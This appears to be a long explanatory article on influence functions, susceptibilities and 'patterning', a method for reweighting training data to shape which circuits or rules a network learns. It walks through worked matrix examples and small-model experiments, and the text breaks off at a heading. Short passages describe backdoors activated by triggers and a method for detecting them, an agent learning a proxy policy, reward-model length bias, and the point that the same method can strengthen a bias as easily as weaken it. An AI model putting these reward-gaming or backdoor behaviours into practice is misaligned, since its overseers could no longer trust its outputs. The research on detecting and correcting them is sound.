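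If λ is this ratio and the researcher averages R retrained models per subset, the measured correlation is the true one divided by √(1 + λ/R). With λ = 3.43, a perfect method would score about 0.48 with one model per subset and 0.77 with five. Low scores on this benchmark are therefore partly due to noise in the benchmark itself, but the noise lowers every method's score by the same factor, so it can't explain a consistent gap between two methods.

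These figures don't apply exactly to the BIF experiment. Vary and colleagues use the standard LDS, which compares subsets for one query at a time and then averages over queries. The formula that Kreer and colleagues print compares queries within one retrained model and then averages over models. It therefore measures how well a method predicts which test images will have a high loss, but someone choosing data wants to know which subset will give the lowest loss.

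### Weaker results in language models

Kreer and colleagues ran one retraining test on a language model, and the BIF did poorly. They fine-tuned Pythia-14M 100 times, each time on a random half of a set of 4,096 Wikipedia passages, and predicted the loss on 256 other passages.

| Method | LDS | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC | 0.221 | 0.125 |
| GradSim | 0.198 | 0.109 |
| BIF | 0.110 | 0.112 |

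The BIF scored half as well as EK-FAC, and worse than a method that ignores curvature. This was its best result from a wide search over sampling settings, whereas on CIFAR-10 the scores had been stable across settings as long as the sampling converged. Kreer and colleagues attribute the gap to the sampling and expect better settings to close it. They may be right, but the theory is of little use to a developer until someone finds those settings, and most of the interest in data curation is in language models.

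Results on whole passages were also unclear for the largest model, Pythia-2.8B. EK-FAC and the BIF each scored 400 training passages for their influence on the model's loss on a query passage, an AI assistant's description of its own objectives. Neither method found passages with an obvious connection to the query. The passages with the highest BIF scores mostly shared common tokens with it, such as full stops and "to".

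A recent experiment raises doubts about influence scores more generally. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four language models with 1 to 7 billion parameters to change how often they declined to answer unanswerable questions. They used EK-FAC to select the 2.5% of the data that should most encourage or discourage this behaviour, then either doubled the weight of those examples or deleted them. The effects were unstable, and some went in the wrong direction. Other weights didn't produce a consistent pattern either.

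Rewriting the answers in the same examples worked much better than reweighting them, and better than rewriting randomly chosen examples. The examples selected by score evidently mattered, but the scores poorly predicted the effect of reweighting them. Luo and colleagues point out that an influence function describes only the effect of an infinitesimal change in weight. Their experiment used the extremes of a single ranking, which is cruder than calculating a weight for every example but close to what a developer might try first.

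### Uses that don't depend on retraining

Some applications use the covariance only to compare how a network processes different inputs, which is less demanding. *The Loss Kernel* (Adam, Furman and Hoogland, 2025) computes it for every pair of inputs and treats a high value as a sign that the network processes both in a similar way. In a small transformer trained on modular addition and division, the method separated the two tasks. Applied to Inception-v1 and 10,000 photographs, it produced a map that broadly followed the standard hierarchy of categories, with animals separate from objects and dogs in their own cluster.

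*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) uses the correlation to detect backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that an attacker has trained into a model and can activate with a trigger. If the loss on a new input correlates only weakly with the losses on a small set of trusted inputs, the model may be processing it abnormally. Across seven attacks and four image datasets, the method averaged a defence score of 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the next best method.

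### Larger models and larger datasets

EK-FAC has to approximate the Hessian before it can score anything, and the cost of this step grows with the cube of a layer's width. The BIF has no such step. Its cost is roughly proportional to

number of draws × (training examples + queries) × parameters

so it grows only in proportion to the size of the model. Kreer and colleagues compared running times on Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, using 400 training passages, 18 queries and 2,000 draws. For the largest models the BIF was about 100 times faster and used the same amount of GPU memory. EK-FAC also needed 41 GiB of disk space to store its approximation for the 2.8-billion-parameter model. On the small CIFAR-10 classifier, where approximating the Hessian is cheap, EK-FAC was about five times faster. The comparison of larger models measured only cost, because retraining them to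 check accuracy would have been too expensive.

As training data is added, the advantage shifts from the BIF to EK-FAC. The BIF needs the loss on every example at every draw, so with 2,000 draws each additional passage requires 2,000 runs through the network. Once EK-FAC has built its approximation, the computation for each additional passage is proportional to the number of queries, which is 18 here.

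Computing a gradient takes about twice as much compute as computing a loss, so training on a passage once takes about as much as three runs through the network. Scoring it with 2,000 draws, at one run per draw, would take more than 600 times as much compute as training on it. A developer choosing data for a large model from a huge corpus could therefore score only a sample this way, and would need another method to extend the scores to the rest.

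In their ICLR 2026 presentation, Kreer and colleagues gave the method's limits as about 50 million tokens and about 3 billion parameters. Wang and colleagues have since exceeded the limit on model size by computing susceptibilities for a 9-billion-parameter reward model. The limit on data matters more for curation. TrackStar, a classical method related to TRAK, has covered a training set of 160 billion tokens for an 8-billion-parameter model, although it can require up to 87 terabytes of storage.

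### Influence that changes during training

Even an accurate score describes only one network at one point in training. Singular learning theory suggests that an example's influence can change during training, because a network may move through several distinct solutions as it learns. The classical formula instead assumes that training has reached a unique minimum, so the order of the data doesn't matter and each example has a fixed influence.

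Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, work out what should happen when the posterior is split between two solutions. Let p be the probability of the first, and let aᵢ and bᵢ be the average losses on example i under the first and second. The covariance is then

Cov(ℓᵢ, ℓⱼ) = average covariance within each solution + p(1 − p)(aᵢ − bᵢ)(aⱼ − bⱼ)

The last term is largest when p is one half, in the middle of the transition. Suppose the average covariance within each solution is 0.01, so example i normally helps with example j. If the new solution lowers the loss on i by 0.4 but raises the loss on j by 0.2, the last term at the midpoint is 0.25 × 0.4 × (−0.2) = −0.02. The total covariance becomes −0.01, so example i appears harmful for a while.

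Lee and colleagues checked the idea in a small network that learned the features of eight plants and animals. It learned broad distinctions first and finer ones later. While it was separating animals from plants, training on "dog" helped it learn "sparrow". Once it began to separate mammals from birds, "dog" made "sparrow" harder to learn. Retraining without "dog" gave a similar pattern over time, although they had chosen the sampling settings that best matched the retraining results. They also tried removing "dog" for only 100 passes through the data, at different points in training. Removing it hurt learning of "cat" most around pass 3,000 and helped most around pass 6,000, in line with the BIF.

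Similar reversals occurred in Pythia-14M. Very early in training, opening brackets helped the model learn closing brackets and vice versa, but the effect soon reversed as the model learned to tell them apart.

Their most relevant experiment for data curation used a transformer with 3 million parameters. They multiplied the weight of tokens in repeated sequences by four for 500 steps at a time, to see how this affected the induction heads, which continue such sequences. During roughly the first 1,500 steps, the extra weight delayed the heads or prevented them from forming properly. Around step 2,000 it made little difference, and after step 4,000 it sped up their formation. The BIF between these tokens, measured in a model trained normally, had indicated when the extra weight would help. All the runs used the same initial weights and data order, so the timing might differ if either changed.

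A score from a finished model can therefore be a poor guide to how much weight an example should have from the start. In this experiment, a developer who measured influence late in training would have found repeated sequences helpful, and could have delayed the induction heads by giving those sequences more weight too early. Measuring at several checkpoints would reveal such changes, but it would multiply the computation required, which already grows quickly with the amount of data. Some classical methods instead add up an example's influence over many checkpoints. The total may be a fair estimate of the effect of a weight that stays constant throughout training, but if an example helps early and harms later, the two effects can cancel and leave a score near zero.

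## How can the measurement be inverted to choose training weights?

A researcher can use a susceptibility matrix to predict how the observables would respond to a change in the training data. Patterning inverts this calculation, starting with the desired change in the observables and solving for a change in the training data that should produce it. Wang and Murfet, who published the method at the machine learning conference ICML 2026, call it the dual of interpretability because it uses the matrix to shape a network's internal structure instead of reading it.

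The researcher trains a model, measures susceptibilities around it, solves for the new data weights, and trains again from the original starting point. Wang and Murfet would eventually like to adjust the data continuously during training, but their published experiments set the weights once, at the beginning.

### Solving for the smallest change

Let dh be a list of small changes to the examples' weights, with one entry per training example, and let dμ be the list of changes in the observables' posterior averages. Leaving out a constant factor, the forward relation is

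dμ = χ dh

where χ is the susceptibility matrix. To forecast the change in one observable, we multiply its susceptibility to each example by the change in that example's weight, then add up the results.

Ordinary matrix inversion can't reverse this, because it needs as many observables as examples. Wang and colleagues had at most 15 observables and 74,508 examples, so countless combinations of weights could meet the same target. Patterning chooses among them with the Moore–Penrose pseudo-inverse, written χ†:

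dh = χ† dμ_target

Wang and Murfet call this the fundamental equation of patterning. It gives the change in weights that meets the target with the smallest sum of squares, which tends to spread the change over many examples. If two documents have identical susceptibilities, changing one document's weight by 0.5 has the same forecast effect as changing each by 0.25, but the sum of squares is 0.25 in the first case and 0.125 in the second. Small changes are also preferable because the forecast is a linear approximation, which is usually less accurate for larger changes.

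Suppose a training set has three documents with these susceptibilities:

| Observable | Document 1 | Document 2 | Document 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra loss | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Poetry loss | 1 | −2 | 1 |

The target is to lower the algebra loss by 1 and leave the poetry loss alone, so dμ_target = (−1, 0). If the changes in weight are s₁, s₂ and s₃, they must satisfy

−s₁ + s₃ = −1

s₁ − 2s₂ + s₃ = 0

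One solution is (0.5, 0, −0.5). Another is (1, 0.5, 0), which adds 0.5 to every entry. Both produce the same mixture, because adding the same amount to every document leaves it unchanged. The pseudo-inverse gives the first solution, which has the smaller sum of squares (0.5, compared with 1.25).

The columns show why this answer works. Moving weight from document 3 to document 1 lowers the algebra loss and leaves the poetry loss unchanged, because both documents raise the poetry loss by the same amount. More weight on document 2 would improve poetry, but the researcher asked only for poetry to stay the same.

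For a larger dataset, we can use a formula that applies whenever no observable's row is a combination of the others:

χ† = χᵀ(χχᵀ)⁻¹

The matrix χχᵀ has only one row and one column per observable. In the example it has 2 and 6 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so multiplying the target by the matrix's inverse gives (−0.5, 0). Each document's weight then changes by −0.5 times its algebra susceptibility plus 0 times its poetry susceptibility. Wang and colleagues describe this as scoring each example by how well its column lines up with the target, after correcting for correlations among the observables. Measuring the susceptibilities takes a great deal of computing, but solving for the weights takes very little.

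If there is only one observable, the inversion only rescales its row. A developer who wanted to lower the loss on a single benchmark would increase the weight of examples in proportion to how much they help, and a BIF would rank the examples in the same order. Patterning differs from plain influence scoring only when the target involves several observables.

### Strong and weak directions

The singular value decomposition explains why some targets need much larger changes in the data than others. It splits the matrix into separate modes:

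χ = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each mode pairs a pattern of changes in the data, v, with a pattern of changes in the observables, u. Shifting the data by one unit along v moves the observables only along u, by σ units, where σ is the mode's singular value.

To invert the matrix, we find how much of the target lies along each mode's u, divide by that mode's σ, and shift the data by the result along its v. A target in a weakly coupled direction, where σ is small, therefore needs a large change in the data.

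This matters most when two observables nearly always move together. Suppose the same three documents have the following effects on algebra and geometry:

| Observable | Document 1 | Document 2 | Document 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra loss | −0.9 | −0.2 | 1.1 |
| Geometry loss | −1.1 | 0.2 | 0.9 |

The two losses rise or fall together in the strong mode, which has a singular value of 2, and move in opposite directions in the weak mode, which has a singular value of about 0.35. Lowering both losses by 1 takes a weight change of (0.5, 0, −0.5). Lowering the algebra loss by 1 while raising the geometry loss by 1 takes a change of about (−1.67, 3.33, −1.67), which is nearly six times as large.

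The solution that lowers the algebra loss by 1 without affecting geometry is to change the weights by roughly (−0.58, 1.67, −1.08). Ranking the documents by their influence on algebra would put document 1 first, but here it loses weight because it helps even more with geometry.

If the target lies along a single mode, the solution is that mode's data pattern divided by its singular value. Wang and Murfet's first experiment targeted a single mode, the one that includes the induction circuit.

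In the linear forecast, other targets cannot be achieved with any weights. Suppose a second set of algebra problems has the same susceptibilities as the first, (−1, 0, 1). No weights can then lower one loss by 1 and leave the other unchanged. The pseudo-inverse returns the least-squares compromise, (0.25, 0, −0.25), which should lower both losses by 0.5. A researcher could not see this mismatch from the weights alone, so it is worth multiplying them by χ to check how much of the target they should achieve.

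A target is also unreachable if none of the available examples affects the observable. Reweighting changes how much each document in a training set counts, but it can't add facts or skills that none of them contain.

### Turning the solution into weights

Ordinary training gives every example a weight of 1. Patterning adds a multiple of the solved direction:

weight of example j = 1 + α × sⱼ

Here sⱼ is the example's entry in χ† dμ_target, and the researcher chooses the strength α. A weight of 1.2 means that the example's loss counts 20% more than usual. For the algebra and poetry example, the weights are

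| | Document 1 | Document 2 | Document 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved direction | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Weight at strength 0.4 | 1.2 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Weight at strength 3 | 2.5 | 1 | −0.5 |

The weights average 1 in both cases because the susceptibilities in each row sum to zero. Estimated rows have sums slightly different from zero, so Wang and colleagues divided by the total weight to correct for this. Their mean weight for one target was 0.966.

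The forecast change in the observables is αβ times the target, where α is the strength and β is the inverse temperature. If β is 1, a strength of 0.4 should lower the algebra loss by 0.4. Wang and colleagues used strengths from 100 to 350, but their β was only about 0.004, and αβ was about 1 for their main target.

Elliott and Murfet point out that the pseudo-inverse gives a direction in which to change the training weights, but the researcher still has to decide how far to change them. The linear approximation becomes less reliable as the change gets larger, so in practice researchers retrain with changes of several sizes and see which works best.

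In the example, document 3's weight becomes negative once the strength exceeds 2. A negative weight trains the model to predict that document less well. This is risky in ordinary language-model training because the loss on a document has no upper limit, so the training algorithm could keep lowering the weighted total by making the document ever less likely. A developer could avoid this by lowering the strength or by replacing negative weights with zero, although replacing them would mean no longer following the solved direction exactly.

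Wang and colleagues had another option because each of their training examples was a pair of answers, one chosen and one rejected. When a weight was negative, they swapped the two labels and used the weight's absolute value. The loss on a swapped pair can't fall below zero, so training can't keep lowering it without limit.

Swapping the labels pushes the reward model in the same direction as a negative weight would, but usually with a different strength. If the model currently scores the chosen answer f points above the rejected one, the swap multiplies the intended push by e^f. The push is about seven times as strong as intended at f = 2 and about one-seventh as strong at f = −2. Wang and colleagues call the swap a heuristic and say they are still looking for a more principled treatment.

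### Inverting a noisy estimate

Researchers have to estimate the susceptibility matrix from a limited number of SGLD samples. In *Linear Response Estimators for Singular Statistical Models*, Elliott and Murfet (2026) proved that under certain conditions the estimates converge to the true susceptibilities as the training set grows. But they warn in their primer on patterning that the inverse of the estimated matrix may still be a poor estimate of the true inverse.

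Dividing by a small singular value magnifies any error in its estimate. Suppose a mode has a true singular value of 0.02 and the estimate is off by 0.01. The correct multiplier is 1/0.02 = 50, but the researcher would use about 33 if the estimate were too high, or 100 if it were too low. The same error in a singular value of 2 would change the multiplier by only about half a percent.

The problem is worse when the true singular value is zero. The pseudo-inverse leaves out any mode with a singular value of exactly zero, because no change in the data can move the observables in that direction. If noise raises the estimate to 0.001, the multiplier jumps from 0 to 1,000. The resulting weights could then be mostly a response to sampling noise, even if every entry in the matrix had only a small error.

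Elliott and Murfet recommend ridge regularisation, which adds a small positive constant c before inverting:

χᵀ(χχᵀ + cI)⁻¹

Here I is the identity matrix. For each mode, the multiplier 1/σ becomes σ/(σ² + c). With c = 0.1, the spurious singular value of 0.001 now has a multiplier of about 0.01 instead of 1,000, and no mode can have a multiplier above 1.6.

This stability comes with a shortfall, because the regularised weights achieve only part of the target. In the algebra and geometry example with c = 0.1, they should achieve about 98% of a target that lowers both losses, but only 55% of one that lowers the algebra loss and raises the geometry loss by the same amount. Increasing c reduces the effect of noise but increases the shortfall in the weak directions. For any fixed c, Elliott and Murfet's convergence result implies that the estimated regularised inverse converges to the regularised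 inverse of the true matrix, so the shortfall remains even with unlimited data.

Wang and colleagues used the ordinary pseudo-inverse and did not investigate whether ridge regularisation would change their results. Retraining still fairly tests the weights they obtained, but either noise in the inversion or a badly chosen target could cause a disappointing result.

### Structural targets and performance targets

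The equation is the same for safety and capability targets. If the two rows in the first example measured a reward model's bias and its loss on coding problems instead of algebra and poetry, the same numbers would produce the same weights. Reversing the target's sign reverses the solved direction, so a researcher who knows how to weaken a bias also knows, to the same approximation, how to strengthen it.

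Wang and Murfet distinguish patterning from ordinary data curation, which targets scores, and from influence functions, which usually target a model's predictions. Patterning is meant to control which internal mechanisms form, and these can differ between models with the same test scores.

Their second experiment, on the bracket task, has a target of this kind. Training accuracy can't serve as the target there because the Nested and Equal-Count rules agree on every training string. The observables are proportional to the local learning coefficients (LLCs) of the two solutions. Since the posterior favours the simpler of two solutions with equal loss, the target lowers the LLC for Nested and raises it for Equal-Count. If the two rows are uncorrelated and of similar size, each string's change in weight is proportional to its Equal-Count susceptibility minus its Nested susceptibility.

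Wang and Murfet propose using the same approach on more serious problems, but have not yet done so. Their example is an agent that is rewarded for reaching a piece of cheese, which is usually but not always in the corner. "Go to the corner" may be a simpler policy than "go to the cheese", and the posterior can give it a higher probability even though it earns less reward. Patterning would look for training examples that make the corner policy more complex and give those examples more weight. They also argue that deleting bad examples may not be enough, because an undesirable pattern can be spread thinly across many documents.

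Even in the bracket task, the structural target depended on a behavioural test. Wang and Murfet sorted networks by their accuracy on strings that satisfy Equal-Count but not Nested to find those that had learned each rule. A developer with such a test could have used the loss on those strings as the observable. The structural method would be more valuable where no test could separate the two solutions, but then the developer would need another way to tell which solution a network had learned.

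In their later work on reward models, Wang and colleagues used benchmark losses as observables. They see this as an advantage because it lets the method address "any bias a benchmark can measure". They also argue that a loss averaged over the local posterior contains more information than a single score, because it reflects the shape of the loss landscape around the trained model, which reflects something about how the model arrives at its answers.

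Elliott and Murfet's analysis gives some reason to doubt that averaging over the posterior adds much. In a regular model, the classical influence function determines the leading part of the susceptibility for any observable with a nonzero gradient at the trained weights, which benchmark losses usually have. The result doesn't cover neural networks, which are singular, but it suggests that patterning with benchmark losses is close to existing influence methods. Wang and colleagues say their method can be read as a form of influence-based data curation that uses the posterior instead of a single set of weights.

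The developer therefore chooses between structural and performance targets, and performance targets are much easier to write down. To make a model better at coding, a developer can target a lower loss on a set of coding problems. Wang and Murfet suggest making a model more honest with a constraint such as "no component should respond to deception patterns in the data". The developer would have to find those patterns and then show that suppressing the response makes the model more honest. Wang and Murfet acknowledge that the connection between their observables and safety properties needs further study.

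A target for general capability would specify a decrease in the loss on each of many unrelated tasks. In the algebra and geometry example, lowering both losses took a far smaller change in the data than separating them, because they were strongly coupled. Broad improvement would likewise be easier than a selective correction if the losses on real benchmarks tend to fall together, but harder if most examples help one task at the expense of another. A researcher could check which case is closer to the truth before retraining anything by computing the singular values for a wide range of benchmarks.

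## Has reweighting by susceptibility changed what small models learn?

In January 2026 Wang and Murfet tested patterning in two small settings. They tried to speed up or block the growth of one circuit in a language model, and to influence which of two rules a network would learn. Both attempts moved the networks in the intended direction, although part of the second worked for a different reason than they had predicted. These were the only demonstrations of patterning until Wang and colleagues applied it to a reward model in September.

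### How the induction circuit works

The first experiment targeted the induction circuit, which continues repeated sequences. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes it as two attention heads in different layers. The first head copies information about each token into the token after it, so in the phrase "Prior Art", "Art" carries a record that "Prior" came before it. When "Prior" appears again, the induction head in the later layer attends to the token with that record and makes "Art" a more likely prediction. This works for any pair of tokens, including pairs that never occurred together in training.

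Olsson and colleagues found that induction heads form early in training, at the same time as a sudden improvement in in-context learning, which is a model's ability to use earlier text to predict later text. They suggested that these heads might account for most in-context learning in large models, though their evidence for large models was mainly correlational. If they were right, data that makes the induction circuit form sooner might also make a model more capable sooner.

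### Reweighting the tokens

Wang and Murfet used a 3-million-parameter transformer from *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024). Baker and colleagues had already found this model's induction circuit on the second principal component of the susceptibility matrix. Each token has 16 susceptibilities, one per attention head, and Wang and Murfet combined these into a single score, the token's position on the second component. Tokens that continue a repeated sequence have strongly negative scores. In the abstract of a biology paper, for example, rare technical terms scored strongly negative only from their second appearance onwards.

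The pseudo-inverse would change each token's weight in proportion to its score, but Wang and Murfet used a simpler rule with four settings:

| Token's score | 0x | 1x | 2x | 4x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or above | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| −2 or below | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

The 1x setting is ordinary training. At 0x, strong examples of repetition contribute nothing to the loss, so the network should learn little from them. An exact shift along the component to promote the circuit would also have reduced the weight of tokens with positive scores, many of which are word endings. The rule left those weights at 1.

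They trained four networks from different random seeds at each setting, 16 in all. Scoring the tokens took about 500 times as much computation as training the original network, so they scored only enough text for about 4,000 training steps. They then repeated that text for up to about 20,000 steps, well past the point where the circuit normally forms.

### Effects on the circuit

To detect induction heads, researchers give a model the same sequence of random tokens twice in a row. A head's prefix-matching score is the share of its attention that goes to the token that came after the current token in the first copy. Random sequences have no meaning that could guide attention, so a high score indicates that the head responds to repetition.

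At 0x, induction heads almost entirely failed to form. At 2x and 4x, they formed sooner than in ordinary training (1x) and ended with higher prefix-matching scores. Networks trained at 1x typically had one induction head and sometimes two, while those trained at 4x often had three. The first-layer heads that pass along the previous token followed a similar pattern.

The susceptibilities of the retrained networks agreed with these scores. At 0x, the heads' average response to repeated sequences was about a tenth of its usual size. Wang and Murfet also measured how much of the variation the second component accounted for in one network per setting. Its share was 0.98% at 0x, 2.96% at 1x, 2.88% at 2x and 2.16% at 4x, so it did not keep growing with extra weight. The 0x setting also had side effects, including changes in the response to numbers, opening brackets and parts of words.

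The direction of these results is clear, but the experiment had no control in which randomly chosen tokens received the same changes in weight. Chen, Luo and Pan included such a control in a similar experiment in *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026). They used classical influence functions to find the training samples that most affected induction heads in Pythia models with 14 to 160 million parameters. Deleting up to 10% of these samples delayed the formation of the heads and duplicating them sped it up, while the same changes to random samples had little effect. The choice of tokens therefore probably mattered in Wang and Murfet's experiment too. The similar results with classical influence functions also mean that susceptibilities are not the only way to get this effect.

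Whether Chen and colleagues deleted or duplicated the influential samples, the heads eventually reached similar strength. The heads kept developing even with 95% of the samples masked during the critical period. Repetition is so common in text that removing the best examples only slows the circuit's development. The 0x setting probably had a larger effect because it removed the training signal from strong examples of repetition wherever they occurred in the scored text.

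Two experiments on networks of the same size appear to conflict. Lee and colleagues found that extra weight on repeated sequences during roughly the first 1,500 steps delayed the formation of induction heads. Wang and Murfet also applied extra weight from the beginning, but the heads formed sooner, possibly because they never removed the weight and its later benefit outweighed any early harm. The two experiments also selected tokens differently.

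As sanity checks, Wang and Murfet also edited the training text by hand, shortening long runs of spaces in one dataset and adding long runs of closing curly brackets to another. Both edits changed the map of the network's susceptibilities as expected. The first disrupted a "fin" of space tokens described in *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025), and the second produced a similar fin for brackets. These checks show that susceptibilities respond to the data, but they don't test whether the patterning equation can be used to choose data, because the researchers designed the edits themselves.

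### A stronger circuit without a better model

Wang and Murfet also measured the loss of one network per setting on the original, unreweighted data. The 1x network had the lowest loss and the 0x network the highest. The curves for 1x, 2x and 0x separated at about the time the circuit normally forms, and the 4x curve separated earlier. Growing more of the circuit, and growing it sooner, did not make a better language model overall.

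With only one seed per setting, small differences between the curves could be due to chance. The comparison also favours ordinary training, since the 1x network was the only one trained on exactly the mixture used in the test. A network trained with more weight on repeated sequences will usually predict them better and other tokens worse. To beat ordinary training on this test, the reweighting would have to speed up learning enough to offset that disadvantage. A developer interested in capabilities would also want to test the networks on specific tasks, which Wang and Murfet did not do.

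Other researchers have changed the amount of repetition in training data in different ways. Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, mixed short sequences of random tokens, each followed by a copy of itself, into the training text of models with 0.13 to 1 billion parameters. At the two smaller sizes, induction heads appeared in earlier layers than with natural text alone. But average scores on 14 standard benchmarks were about the same, and the largest model did best on 19 simpler tests of in-context learning when trained on natural text alone. Models trained only on natural text also predicted new text better at every size.

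They then switched off the strongest induction heads in each of the largest models. On the simpler tests, the model trained on natural text lost 19.5% of its score and the one trained with copied sequences lost 14.5%. The added data had not made the model more dependent on its induction heads. Since the copied sequences replaced some natural text, part of the poorer performance may come from training on less natural text.

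Chen and colleagues had somewhat more positive results. Strengthening the induction heads improved in-context learning and suppressing them worsened it, as measured by how much lower a model's loss was late in a passage than near the beginning. They also used a language model to write programs that generate artificial text with the same repetitive structure as the influential samples. Adding this text raised induction-head scores by about 10 to 16% in four sizes of Pythia model, but general language-modelling loss and recall of facts stayed about the same.

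The opposite experiment suggests that overall loss can also be misleading. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (Şahin, Feucht and colleagues, 2025) trained a 1-billion-parameter model while ignoring its loss on every token that it could have predicted by copying an earlier pair. This is close to the 0x setting, but a simple rule, not susceptibilities, determined which 31.7% of the tokens to exclude. Only one attention head ever reached a prefix-matching score above 80%, compared with 12 in a model trained normally.

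After 5,000 steps, the altered model's loss on held-out text was 3.76, and the normal model's was 2.67. A third model that ignored the same number of tokens, chosen at random, had a loss of 2.70, so the altered model's higher loss came almost entirely from which tokens it ignored. But the altered model could still learn tasks from examples when it could not copy the answer, such as naming the capital of Egypt after seeing the capitals of Greece and China. Across 34 such tasks, its average accuracy at the end of training was 19.5%, close to the normal model's 20.6%. When the researchers kept the correct answer out of the examples, the altered model scored 22.1% and the normal one 15.1%.

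A circuit, overall loss and useful skills can therefore change in different directions, so the loss curves in Wang and Murfet's experiment are good evidence that prediction did not improve overall but weaker evidence about any particular skill.

### Choosing between two bracket rules

The second experiment used the bracket task from Li and colleagues, where the Nested and Equal-Count rules agree on every training string. We can picture each string as a path that goes up one step for every opening bracket and down one for every closing bracket. The Equal-Count rule accepts any path that ends at height zero. The Nested rule also requires that the path never go below zero.

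The strings on which the rules disagree serve as an out-of-distribution test, because the network saw none of that kind in training. Li and colleagues treat Nested as the correct rule, so a network scores 1 if it follows Nested perfectly and 0 if it follows Equal-Count perfectly.

When two solutions have equal loss, the posterior gives more weight to the simpler one, which has the lower local learning coefficient (LLC). Data that changes the LLCs should therefore be able to change which solution gets more weight. To a first approximation, the odds in favour of the simpler solution are n^Δλ, where n is the number of training examples and Δλ is the difference between the LLCs. With 200,000 examples, a difference of 0.5 would give odds of about 450 to 1.

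Gradient descent need not follow these odds. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) offers some support for a connection, since the LLC tracked when small networks began to generalise to new data. But *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) suggests that the loss and the LLC influence gradient descent through a still unknown principle. The bracket experiment therefore tested both the theory and the data.

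### Finding the strings that matter

Wang and Murfet started with 30 networks from the earlier study, chosen to include some that followed each rule. They measured how extra weight on each of 1,024 training strings would affect the networks' LLCs. For each string, they averaged the susceptibilities separately for the three networks with the highest out-of-distribution accuracy (all about 0.91) and the three with the lowest (between 0 and 0.11). The difference between the two averages is the susceptibility gap.

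If adding weight to a string raises the LLC of Equal-Count three times as fast as that of Nested, both rules become more complex, but Equal-Count more so. Adding the string to the data should therefore favour Nested. A string that raises the LLC of Nested faster should favour Equal-Count.

Two kinds of invalid string stood out. "Almost nested" strings are valid except for two extra closing brackets at the end, as in "(())))". Judging by the measurements, these would raise the complexity of Nested. "Almost equal" strings have two more brackets of one kind than the other, and their paths are below zero more than above it, as in "))(())". Wang and Murfet expected these to raise the complexity of Equal-Count. Some valid strings had slightly more extreme gaps in the second direction, but Wang and Murfet found no clear pattern in them and used the invalid ones.

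The researchers wrote a program to generate new strings of each kind, rather than simply giving the measured strings more weight. They added several copies of each and removed randomly chosen invalid strings from the original data. The experiment therefore combined reweighting with synthetic data, and the susceptibilities influenced the final dataset only through the researchers' own description of the pattern. They trained 100 new networks on each dataset, using ten random initialisations and ten data orders.

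| Dataset | Copies added | Original strings removed | Rule it should favour | Mean out-of-distribution accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 0 | – | 0.310 |
| Almost Nested | 36,600 | 36,600 | Equal-Count | 0.004 |
| Almost Equal | 76,000 | 67,100 | Nested | 0.497 |

With the Almost Nested data, all 100 networks learned Equal-Count. The Almost Equal data moved the average in the other direction, but less decisively. Wang and Murfet attribute the difference to how rare the strings already were. Among 100,000 random strings, about 500 are almost nested and 3,700 are almost equal, so more of what the Almost Nested data adds is new.

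### The right result for a different reason

Before retraining, Wang and Murfet measured the LLCs of 15 of the original networks on all three datasets. As predicted, the Almost Nested data substantially raised the LLC of networks that followed Nested and barely changed it for those that followed Equal-Count.

The Almost Equal data was supposed to make Equal-Count more complex, but the LLC fell for every network, and fell much further for those that followed Nested. In effect, the new data made Nested simpler. The balance between the two rules still shifted towards Nested, so the susceptibility gap correctly predicted which rule would benefit, but not how the data would help it.

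Wang and Murfet suggest that the change in the data may have been too large for a linear approximation. This is plausible, since the added strings made up about 70% of all invalid examples in the Almost Equal dataset. They made up about 37% in the Almost Nested dataset, also a large change, but there the prediction held.

The structure of the strings may offer a more intuitive explanation. An almost-nested string goes below zero only at the end, so counting is the easiest way for a network to reject it. An almost-equal string is hard to reject by counting, because the totals differ by only two, but its path goes below zero early and often. Someone who understood both rules might have thought of these strings without measuring anything. Wang and Murfet did not compare their datasets with ones designed by hand, so it is unclear how much susceptibilities add when a researcher already understands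 the alternatives.

It is also unclear what the networks trained on the Almost Equal data learned. The program that generated the added strings required each path to have spent at least as many steps below zero as above at every point. An opening bracket would put the path above zero on its first step, so every added string starts with a closing bracket. A network could reject them all by looking at the first bracket, and a few networks in the original study did judge unfamiliar strings that way. A network using this shortcut would score roughly half on the out-of-distribution test, so we can't tell from the average of 0.497 how many networks learned the full Nested rule. Wang and Murfet interpret the shift as more networks learning Nested. In the original study, only one-layer networks trained without weight decay (a penalty on large weights) ended up using the shortcut, which makes it less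 likely in deeper ones.

### A correction or a gain in capability?

Both rules give the same answer for every string in the altered datasets, so the researchers changed how networks handle unfamiliar inputs without training them on any string where the rules disagree. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues warn that training could settle on a simplified version of the intended behaviour. If developers could make that less likely using only ordinary data, they might prevent a fault that none of their tests would reveal.

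The same change could also count as an improvement in ability, since a network that follows Nested gives correct answers on a wider range of strings than one that only counts brackets. Developers might also want a model to learn a general method for arithmetic instead of shortcuts that happen to work on the training problems. Whether we call this a correction or a capability gain depends mostly on why the developer wanted it. The method also works in reverse, since the Almost Nested data led every network to the cruder rule.

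Wang and Murfet's experiment has an important limitation as a way to create new abilities, though, because measuring the gap required networks that had already learned each rule. Networks trained on the original data already answered about a third of the disputed strings correctly, and some scored above 0.9. The altered data changed how often training reached a solution it could already reach. A developer who wanted an ability that no existing model had would have no model from which to measure the second row of the matrix.

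## Has it worked on a model with billions of parameters?

In September 2026, Wang and colleagues applied patterning to a reward model with 9 billion parameters, about 3,000 times as many as the transformer in the induction experiment. They greatly reduced the model's tendency to score long answers too highly. But the model did not clearly improve at telling correct answers from incorrect ones, and its score on a more independent test fell.

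### How length gets into the reward

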